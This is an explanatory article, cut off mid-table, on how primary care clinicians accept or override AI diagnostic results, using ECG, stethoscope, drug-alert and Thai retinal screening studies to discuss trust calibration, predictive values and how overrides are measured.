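# How primary care clinicians accept or override AI diagnostic results

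## What overriding an AI result means, and when trust is calibrated

Primary care is the part of a health system that patients usually reach first, such as general practices, health centres and walk-in clinics. AI systems are now used there to analyse retinal photographs, electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), heart sounds, chest X-rays and clinical notes, often within seconds or minutes. The result usually goes to a non-specialist clinician, meaning a general practitioner (GP), nurse, clinical officer or similar worker who is not an expert in the condition. That clinician can act on the result or override it. An override is a decision not to follow an AI result or recommendation that the clinician has seen.

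One such decision arose at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, where software read patients' ECGs for signs of low ejection fraction, a weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber that can lead to heart failure. When the software flagged a patient, the patient's primary care clinician received an email suggesting an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022) spoke to 29 of these clinicians for *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*. One had received three alerts and knew all three patients well, including one with end-stage liver failure. The clinician first thought the alert could not be valid, then immediately corrected this to "not necessarily not valid, but is it correct?"

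The hesitation is reasonable. The software used only the ECG, and though the patient's heart may well have been weak, that doesn't settle whether a scan would help someone so ill with another condition. One clinician also said the scan cost several thousand dollars, and another disliked the idea of a "cold call" to tell a patient about possible heart failure because a computer had flagged it.

### Why primary care makes the judgement hard

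Most primary care patients do not have the disease that a given test looks for. Heart failure affects about 2% of the UK population, according to NIHR Imperial BRC's *AI stethoscope to diagnose heart failure earlier* (2025). In the Mayo trial, clinicians diagnosed low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients with the AI and 1.6% without it, as the review *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports. Heart failure is also easy to miss, because its symptoms overlap with those of more common conditions, and missing it is harmful. NIHR Imperial BRC reports that 80% of patients with heart failure are diagnosed only when they need emergency care.

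Clinicians also have little time. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians spent a median of about 13 minutes on a visit, or about 16 when an AI tool was checking their notes. At Mayo, the alerts often arrived between visits, and one clinician estimated that acting on one meant an extra half-hour phone call.

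Primary care clinicians may have no specialist nearby to settle a doubtful result. Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for roughly 4.5 million patients with diabetes, and a specialist's reading of a retinal photograph can take up to ten weeks. In Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the primary care after a three-year course and a supervised internship, often with few diagnostic tests available.

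Clinicians also often never learn whether they were right, which leaves those who override an AI result with little basis for doing better next time. Penda's staff phone patients eight days after a visit, but about 60% of the visits in the study still had no recorded outcome. The feedback that does arrive can be misleading. Patients given medicines that reviewing physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards than patients given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they were happy with what they got.

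### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary for these problems comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and it predates current medical AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the manufacturer Honeywell, distinguished the use of automation from its misuse and disuse. Misuse was their term for over-reliance, and disuse for neglect of automation that could have helped. (They had a fourth term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a job without regard for the people left working with the result.)

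Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) tied misuse and disuse of automation to the operator's trust. In one of its examples of misuse, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. In an example of disuse, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

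Over-reliance means following AI output that is wrong. It is also called automation bias when the AI replaces the clinician's own checking. Under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the clinician's behaviour, meaning what they do with the output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect what people do.

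British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* describes a device recently trialled in British general practice. A GP holds it to the patient's chest, and a phone then shows whether the patient is at risk of heart failure. After 12 months, 70% of the practices that had the device had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Mihir Kelshiker, who co-led the study, attributed some of the decline to extra steps in routine care and poor integration with patient records, but he still credited the device with diagnostic accuracy. This is mostly non-use, which differs from overriding because a clinician who never runs or opens the AI tool has no result to override.

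Non-use and overriding are harder to tell apart when the AI runs automatically. Penda's tool shows a red pop-up when it detects a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge it but can keep the original decision. Korom and colleagues point out that an alert left red may mean that the clinician never saw it, did not read it, or read it and chose not to act. Only the last of these is an override, and some overrides seem medically sound. One Penda clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medication down.

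### Calibration

In Lee and See's account, trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them (distrust) leads to disuse. They say trust should also have good resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and that it should be specific to the function and the moment. A GP might have good reason to trust the same device more for detecting an irregular heartbeat than for detecting heart failure, or to trust it less when the recording is noisy.

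Calibrated reliance applies the same idea to behaviour. The clinician follows the AI when it is likely to be right and rejects it when it is likely to be wrong. This depends on which results the clinician rejects, not only on how many. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a clinician who knows this rejects ten results at random and follows the rest. On average, nine of the ten rejected results will be right. The clinician will then be correct in 82 cases (81 right results followed and one wrong result rejected), compared with 90 from following every result. If following a wrong result and rejecting a right one are equally harmful, overriding helps only when more than half of the overridden results are wrong. That standard is hard to meet when the AI is 90% accurate, and a general feeling that the AI "sometimes makes mistakes" is not nearly enough to meet it.

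The AI can be right or wrong, and the clinician can accept or reject its result, which makes four combinations. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) counts how often each occurred in an experiment with 68 health professionals, 59 of them nurses. Participants judged AI recommendations on short written cases, and the researchers had deliberately made just over half of the recommendations wrong.

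| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance (568) | Under-reliance (112) |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance (374) | Appropriate override (374) |

Participants rejected about one in six of the right recommendations and accepted half of the wrong ones. The rejections include 50 cases with no recorded answer, all from the half of the experiment that had a 45-second limit. On a seven-point trust scale, participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones, after adjustment for other factors. So on average they seem to have sensed a problem with the wrong recommendations, yet they still accepted half of them. A trust questionnaire alone would have made their trust look better calibrated than their decisions did. These were written cases, and the error rate was far higher than anyone would tolerate in a clinic, so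 the proportions should not be applied to real patients.

In ordinary practice, recording whether a clinician accepted an AI result is much easier than establishing whether the result was right. Software can often log the clinician's decision, but checking the result takes a reference standard, a test or expert judgement that serves as the correct answer, and many patients never have one. An override rate alone therefore doesn't show how many rejections were correct. Direct evidence on calibration is fairly thin. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 11 studies out of 57 that reported clinicians' trust matching the AI's competence.

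### What a positive result is worth when disease is rare

The accuracy of a diagnostic test is usually described by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. A clinician looking at a flagged patient needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested.

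Take 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have the disease, and an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI flags** | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| **AI clears** | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The AI catches 18 of the 20 patients with the disease. It also flags a tenth of the 980 without it, and a tenth of a large group is a lot of people. The positive predictive value is 18 out of 116, or about 16%. In general, with prevalence *p*:

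$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

With the same AI and a prevalence of 10%, the positive predictive value rises to 50%. A negative result is much safer to accept. At a prevalence of 2%, 882 of the 884 patients with a negative result are free of the disease, though 98% of all patients were free of it before the test.

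The British AI stethoscope is a real example. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *AI stethoscope rolled out to GP clinics in north west London* gives its sensitivity as 91% and its specificity as 80%. At 2% prevalence, those figures imply that only about 8% of flagged patients have heart failure. In the trial, about a third did, based on Digital Health's report that a blood test or heart scan ruled it out in two-thirds of the patients flagged. The most likely explanation is that GPs used the device when they already had some suspicion, since the trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, left its use to their discretion. A prevalence of around 10% among the people tested would give roughly the one-third observed.

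Developers can reduce false positives by setting a stricter threshold, but the AI will usually miss more disease. If specificity in the example rose to 95% and sensitivity fell to 80%, the AI would flag 65 patients instead of 116, and 16 of them would have the disease. The predictive value would rise to about 25%, but the AI would miss four patients with the disease instead of two. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review of AI for ECGs, suggests leaning towards specificity in broad outpatient screening and towards sensitivity in patients who have symptoms or high risk.

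Human-factors researchers had worked through the same arithmetic for machine alarms. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted that even very sensitive detectors often produce mostly false warnings when the danger is rare, and that operators then respond slowly or not at all. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on designers who set alarm thresholds without considering the base rate, or how common the condition is. In clinical settings the result is called alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts because too many are unhelpful. It can set in quickly, and alerts about conditions the clinician already knows about can also cause it. One Mayo clinician told Barry and colleagues that, after a couple of alerts about patients with known heart disease, "I started almost disregarding"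 them.

### Doubting the diagnosis and skipping the test

A clinician can be right that a flagged patient probably doesn't have the disease and still be wrong to do nothing. Assuming that each of the 116 flagged patients is disease-free would be correct 84% of the time, but if the clinician did nothing about any of them, 18 patients who could have had a diagnosis would go without one.

Whether to act on a flag depends on the expense and risk of the next step. A flag raises a patient's chance of disease from 2% to about 16%, so confirmatory testing finds one case for every six or seven flagged patients, against one in 50 if the clinic tested everybody. Testing seems worthwhile for most flagged patients when the next step is a blood test such as NT-proBNP, which Imperial College London's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics* describes as the current gold standard for detecting heart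 failure. If the next step were an echocardiogram at, say, $3,000, each case found would cost roughly $19,000, which could arguably be justified. Starting long-term treatment on the flag alone would mean treating 98 people without the disease to reach 18 with it. That would make sense only if the benefit to each patient with the disease were more than about five times the harm to each patient without it.

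Whether the AI was "right" therefore depends on whether its output is a diagnosis or a recommendation. If the flag is a diagnosis of heart failure, it is wrong for 98 of the 116 patients, and rejecting it is usually correct. If it is a recommendation to order a blood test, it may be sound for nearly all of them, and rejecting it would be under-reliance. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* favors the second reading, treating a positive result as a prompt for review and, where appropriate, further testing.

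The Mayo patient with liver failure is an example of the opposite mismatch. The flag may have been accurate, but the scan would still have been pointless if no finding would have changed the patient's care. A researcher who graded a decision to skip that scan only by the state of the patient's heart could record a sensible override as a mistake.

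## How overrides are counted, and what a count can show

Researchers counted overrides in electronic prescribing long before AI systems began reading ECGs in clinics. When a clinician enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's record and may show an alert, for instance about a recorded allergy or a drug interaction. The clinician can then change the order or override the alert. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the clinician faces a similar decision with an AI result.

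*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated that clinicians override an average of about 80% of drug-interaction alerts. Rates this high could mean that clinicians are ignoring serious warnings, or that most of the warnings should be ignored.

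### Drug-safety alerts

One large study in Poly and colleagues' review examined whether overrides were appropriate. It covered outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011, when clinicians overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers reviewed the charts behind 600 overrides and judged about half of the overrides appropriate. That share varied greatly between types of alert.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
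|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but their overrides were usually appropriate for allergy alerts and usually inappropriate for kidney alerts. If the reviewed charts were representative, clinicians inappropriately overrode about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and 69 of every 100 kidney alerts.

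A framework published in 2012 judges the alert and the response separately. Following an appropriate alert is a success, and rejecting an inappropriate one is a justifiable override. Rejecting an appropriate alert is non-adherence, and following an inappropriate one is an unintended adverse consequence. The matching terms for AI are appropriate reliance, appropriate override, under-reliance and over-reliance. To count all four categories, reviewers have to examine accepted alerts as well as overridden ones. *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* (McCoy, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) noted that most studies had evaluated only overrides that were appropriate or justifiable.

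Reporting hasn't improved much since. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate, and only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall from baseline in the rate of appropriate responses. A rising override rate alone wouldn't show fatigue, because clinicians might be getting better at spotting useless alerts.

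It is also unclear how much patients gain when clinicians follow alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing. The odds of the harmful interactions they targeted fell by 14%, but the uncertainty range was from a 44% fall to a 34% rise. A low override rate therefore seems like a poor goal in itself.

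### Measures used for AI

The raw override rate is the simplest measure:

$$\text{Override rate} = \frac{\text{AI results the clinician saw and rejected}}{\text{AI results the clinician saw}}$$

Studies of AI advice often report two related figures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as follows:

$$\text{Agreement fraction} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the AI}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

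$$\text{Switch fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions changed to match the AI}}{\text{decisions where the first answer differed from the AI's}}$$

Agreement can be high even when the AI has no influence. If a GP and an AI would independently give the same answer on 85 of 100 X-rays, agreement will be at least 85% as long as the GP never abandons a shared answer. The switch fraction avoids this by including only cases where the two initially disagree, but it requires the clinician to record an answer before seeing the AI's. It also counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong.

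*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) splits the switch fraction by whether the person or the AI was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse.

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person changed to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

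$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept their own right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

Suppose a GP thinks a chest X-ray is clear, and the AI correctly flags a nodule. If the GP changes their mind, relative AI reliance (RAIR) goes up. If the X-ray is clear and the GP rejects a false flag, relative self-reliance (RSR) goes up. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a perfect decision-maker would score 1 on each.

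The two scores need to be read together, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. They asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's answer, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right half the time. Without explanations, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. Participants who at first disagreed with the AI therefore switched to its answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answer either way, so Schemmer and colleagues seem too generous in taking the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgement, the switching rates were 39% and 31%, which suggests participants were slightly better at telling right advice from wrong.

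A single combined score can also mislead. If an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants who saw explanations were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They overrode 38% of the wrong advice, compared with 40% without explanations, a difference well within chance.

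Researchers haven't settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR), while 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. Definitions of over-reliance can also conflict. If the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the older definition counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people, so they are more informative about how to measure reliance than about what a GP or nurse would do.

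### Two clinicians with the same override rate

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two clinicians each override 20 of its results.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI results rejected (out of 10) | 8 | 2 |
| Right AI results rejected (out of 90) | 12 | 18 |
| Total overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Correct final decisions (out of 100) | 86 | 74 |

A clinician who accepted every result would make 90 correct decisions. Each wrong result a clinician rejects adds one correct decision, and each right result they reject removes one. Clinician A therefore makes 90 + 8 − 12 = 86 correct decisions, and Clinician B makes 90 + 2 − 18 = 74.

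Clinician B does no better than someone who picks 20 results at random, who would also reject two wrong results and 18 right ones on average. Clinician A has real skill, rejecting 80% of the wrong results but only 13% of the right ones, and still does worse than the AI alone. The trouble is that right results outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. If *e* is the AI's error rate, overriding improves accuracy only when

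$$\frac{\text{share of wrong results rejected}}{\text{share of right results rejected}} > \frac{1 - e}{e}$$

When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, overrides improve accuracy only if the clinician is more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong result as a right one. Clinician A is six times as likely, so A's overrides lower accuracy. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the threshold would be four, and A's overrides would raise accuracy from 80% to about 85%. A clinician whose overrides helped with one tool could therefore start to lower accuracy after an upgrade, even with the same skill.

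All of this treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If following a wrong result does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, Clinician A's overrides prevent more harm than they cause. For the same to be true of Clinician B's overrides, following a wrong result would have to do more than nine times as much harm.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the harm from overriding too often or too rarely from the harm of overriding the wrong cases. Their reliance level, γ, is the probability that a person follows the AI when their own first answer differs from it:

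$$\gamma = \Pr[\text{final decision} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{first answer} \neq \text{AI's answer}]$$

They then compare four scores, which can be counts of correct decisions or any other measure of payoff:

- *B* is what the person actually achieves.
- *R*₀ is the better of always following the AI and always following the person's first answer.
- *R* is the best score from choosing between those two answers case by case, using the information available.
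- *R*ₘ(γ) is the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does, but picks the cases perfectly.

$$\text{Reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m(\gamma)}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{Discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m(\gamma) - B}{R - R_0}$$

Suppose that both clinicians initially disagreed with the AI on all ten of its errors, and that the cases contained enough information to spot them. The best possible score is then 100, and *R*₀ is 90. Overriding 20 results when only ten are wrong means rejecting at least ten correct ones, so *R*ₘ is also 90. Both clinicians lose ten correct decisions by overriding too often, which is a reliance loss of 1. Clinician A loses another four by overriding the wrong cases, and Clinician B loses another 16, which gives discrimination losses of 0.4 and 1.6.

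Following an AI too often and following it on the wrong questions need different remedies. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Participants also followed it somewhat too often, which the original researchers had suspected was the problem, but this reduced their performance very little. Telling them to trust the AI less would probably have done almost nothing.

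### What the records leave out

RAIR, RSR and both of Guo and colleagues' losses can be calculated only when the correct answer is known. A GP who accepts an AI flag orders a test that shows whether the flag was right. GPs usually order no test after rejecting a flag, so the correct answer is often unknown for rejected results.

Suppose an AI flags 100 patients, and a GP tests 50 of them and dismisses the rest. Ten of the tests are positive. About ten of the dismissed patients also have the disease if the GP chose whom to test more or less at random, but none do if the GP picked out everyone who had it. The clinic's records would look the same in both cases. The most direct way to tell them apart is to test a random sample of the dismissed patients, though this means testing people a clinician has already judged not to need it. Following patients' records for later diagnoses is cheaper, but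 it can take years and misses patients who are never diagnosed.

The clinician's initial judgment, made before seeing the software's output, is often missing too. Prescribing software records it incidentally, because the clinician has already entered an order when the alert appears. But if an AI flags an ECG before the clinician has considered heart failure, there is no initial judgment to compare with the final decision.

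Drug-alert researchers usually have experts review the charts in place of the missing test. Reviewers within a study tend to agree closely. Poly and colleagues report kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies.

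Some of that variation reflects real differences between clinics and alerts, but probably not all of it. The large outpatient study judged 12% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate, while *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports 68% for primary care practices over the same three years. Its sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Both features should, if anything, lower the share of appropriate overrides, so the two teams were probably applying different standards. For kidney alerts, Poly and colleagues' review puts the appropriate share at 12% in the large study and 29% in the one by Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. High agreement within a team shows that its members applied the same criteria,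 but those criteria may still be too strict or too lenient.

Even the clinician's response can be hard to code. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many physicians backed out of an order when an alert appeared and then entered the same order again. The study counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours, although a simple log would show an accepted alert. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* describes a machine-learning alert in primary care that suggests naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The investigators plan to count separately the cases where a clinician clicks "Accept" but leaves the order unsigned. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* is stricter, counting only actions such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis as responses. A clinician who puts off a decision until the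 next visit would count as not having responded.

Overrides are even harder to count when AI comments on clinical notes, because a clinician might accept one suggestion, edit another and ignore a third. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have developed measures of reliance on AI mostly for accept-or-reject decisions with a fixed right answer, which generated text often lacks.

A clinician's lack of response to an alert is the most ambiguous outcome to count. Some of the reviews that Ray and colleagues examined could count it as an override, and the share of alerts "left in red" at Penda's clinics has the same weakness. Software could record whether the clinician opened the alert and for how long. This would identify alerts that were never opened, but it wouldn't show whether the clinician read the ones that were.

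### Three readings of an override

Even when the record establishes that a clinician saw an AI result and rejected it, the clinician might have made an error, known something about the patient that the AI did not, or reacted to a fault in the tool.

An override looks like clinician error when a later test confirms the AI's result and nothing else in the patient's situation justified inaction. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to dangerous falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome (a potentially serious drug reaction). The clinician's stated reason may help explain an override, but only if someone checks it. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons for overriding a drug alert, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that it gives little insight into alert fatigue. Reviewers could check the chart for evidence that any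 monitoring took place.

Local knowledge can justify an override even when the AI is right, as with the Mayo Clinic patient whose liver failure might have made a heart scan pointless. It may also explain much of the override pattern in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which studied warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how the body breaks them down. Clinicians in family and internal medicine overrode 52% of the alerts, compared with 4% in emergency care. The gap was even wider by patient history, with clinicians overriding 60% of alerts for patients who had taken this class of drug before and only about 4% (calculated from the study's counts) for those who had not.

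A family doctor who knows that a patient has taken a painkiller for years without trouble has relevant evidence. But clinicians might also be renewing old prescriptions out of habit, and some patients may have taken a drug without tolerating it well. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to check whether the earlier use had caused problems and whether the clinician knew if it had.

A fault in the tool is more likely when many clinicians override the same alert for the same reason and a check shows that they were right. Allergy alerts often fit this description. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses records of drugs that patients have already tolerated to look for false alarms. Whether an override reflects a fault in the tool or the clinician's local knowledge depends on what information the software had. The Penda clinician who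 got red alerts for prescribing injections had already documented that the patient was vomiting, so the override looks like the result of a fault in the tool. If the vomiting had been missing from the notes, the same override would have reflected local knowledge. One test is to give the tool the missing information. If overrides then fall and patients do no worse, the clinicians were probably compensating for a gap in the tool.

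Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue should produce similar override rates whatever the alert is about, and they note that rates in the large outpatient study varied a lot by alert type. They suggest that clinicians may instead have misjudged how much the interaction alerts mattered, or that those alerts were badly designed. That is plausible for interactions, but fatigue seems a better explanation for overrides of the allergy, age and kidney alerts. Clinicians overrode each of these three types between 77% and 79% of the time, although the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 92% to 12%.

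A fault in the tool can also cause clinician error later. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. A reviewer who saw only the harmed patient's chart would blame the clinician, and would need the clinician's earlier alerts to see how the habit formed.

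## Retinal screening in Thailand and the United States

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of the vision loss. Clinics screen for it by photographing the retina and looking for signs such as leaking or blocked vessels. A Google team introduced AI screening in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs and received the results. Some American primary care clinics use autonomous systems, which give results without a clinician's interpretation. In both countries, many decisions that affect patients come before or after the AI's result.

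### Thai screening before the AI

Thailand set up a national screening programme in 2013 and aimed to screen at least 60% of patients with diabetes in each region. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that the programme had screened fewer than half of these patients each year since, partly because it lacked trained people to grade the retinal photographs. Half of the country's ophthalmologists practised in Bangkok. The rest usually worked in provincial hospitals, 100 km or more from where most patients with diabetes lived.

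Nurses made the first assessment themselves, and *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that their skill varied. Most felt comfortable judging whether retinopathy was present but couldn't tell how severe it was. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one nurse said. Nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks and got answers one to two weeks later. Some sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually heard back within days. A nurse's first impression therefore already affected how soon a specialist looked at the photographs, and a patient whose disease the nurse had missed could wait longest.

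Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues compared the programme's graders with Google's algorithm on about 25,000 images from 13 health regions. Nurses had graded the images in five regions, a technician in one and ophthalmologists in the other seven. An international panel of retinal specialists supplied the reference standard. For disease serious enough to refer, the graders had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 98%, while the algorithm had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%. The graders' sensitivity ranged from 41% in one region to 91% in another. The panel had mostly judged images on which grader and algorithm disagreed, which can make both look better than they are. Correcting for this lowered sensitivity to 61% for the graders and 86% for the algorithm.

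About 12% of the images showed referable disease. At that prevalence, the uncorrected rates suggest that when the algorithm flagged an image the grader had cleared, the disease was present roughly 42% to 61% of the time. A grader who overrode every such flag would therefore be wrong about half the time. Because a missed case can lead to vision loss, following the flag was probably the better policy. However, the graders had not seen the algorithm's results, and some might have changed their minds if they had.

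### Images the software could not grade

Beede's team put the algorithm into 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, and visited them regularly over eight months to observe and interview the nurses. They wanted to learn how the system worked in a clinic as well as how accurate it was. In principle, the system could give a result in under ten minutes.

The software often gave no result because it was designed to reject photographs below a certain quality, in which a blur or dark patch could hide signs of disease. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The trade journal Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39%, presumably because clinics differed. Google had trained the algorithm on high-quality scans, while the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an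 hour, often in poor light. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, also cites a lack of suitable rooms for photography and notes that repeat photographs lengthened visits for already overburdened staff.

At first, a rejected image led automatically to a referral, so the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses found these referrals especially frustrating when they believed the photograph showed no disease. Some spent time retaking or editing the picture in the hope that the software would accept it.

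The software had made no diagnosis in these cases, so the nurses were disputing the referral. Whether they were right depends partly on whether the photograph was good enough to read. In the 2019 comparison, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had specialists review a sample of images whose gradability for retinopathy was in dispute. The specialists agreed with the algorithm 71% of the time and with the regional grader 29%.

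But a nurse could be wrong about the photograph and still be right that the patient didn't need to travel. About 10% of people with diabetes worldwide have vision-threatening retinopathy, according to *Planning an artificial intelligence diabetic retinopathy screening program*. If patients with ungradable photographs were typical, about nine in ten of those who traveled would not have it. They may not be typical, since cataracts and other eye problems can make a photograph ungradable. Even so, the nurses' suspicion that many of these referrals were unnecessary seems reasonable.

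The researchers eventually changed the rule. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began reviewing the ungradable images alongside the patients' medical records to confirm that a referral was necessary. The nurses had therefore been complaining about a real fault in how the clinics were using the tool.

### How nurses worked with the system

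Internet connections also caused problems because the software had to upload each photograph to the cloud for analysis. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that connection failures sometimes forced clinics to reschedule appointments. These delays reduced the system's main advantage over the old method, that patients could get their results before they went home.

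An immediate result could also lead to an immediate referral, and some nurses worried about the time, money and travel a referral would require of patients. Patients had to agree to take part in the study, and NZ Optics reports that these worries led some nurses to discourage them from joining. Patients who did not join had no AI result for a nurse to override. Discouraging them may also have affected who was in the accuracy study. If nurses mainly discouraged the patients who would find travel hardest, the study would have underestimated how difficult referrals were for the wider population.

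Before the system arrived, nurses hoped to learn from it how to read photographs better. Several also hoped it would help them persuade doctors who dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues, and another said the system "could confirm what we already know." Once it was running, nurses could identify a positive screening result on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

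A nurse who values the AI because she hopes it will confirm her judgment might use it to settle arguments when it agrees with her and discount it when it doesn't. Her reliance would then be poorly calibrated, even if she trusted the system highly. Nurses described what they wanted and what annoyed them in the interviews, but we can't tell from their accounts how often this happened.

### The prospective accuracy study

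The fieldwork ran alongside a larger study of the system's accuracy in nine primary care sites. That study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), enrolled 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system screened patients during their visit, and regional retina specialists then read every image again as a safety measure, a practice known as over-reading. A separate panel of retina specialists provided the reference standard. The table gives the results for vision-threatening disease.

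| | AI system | Specialist over-readers |
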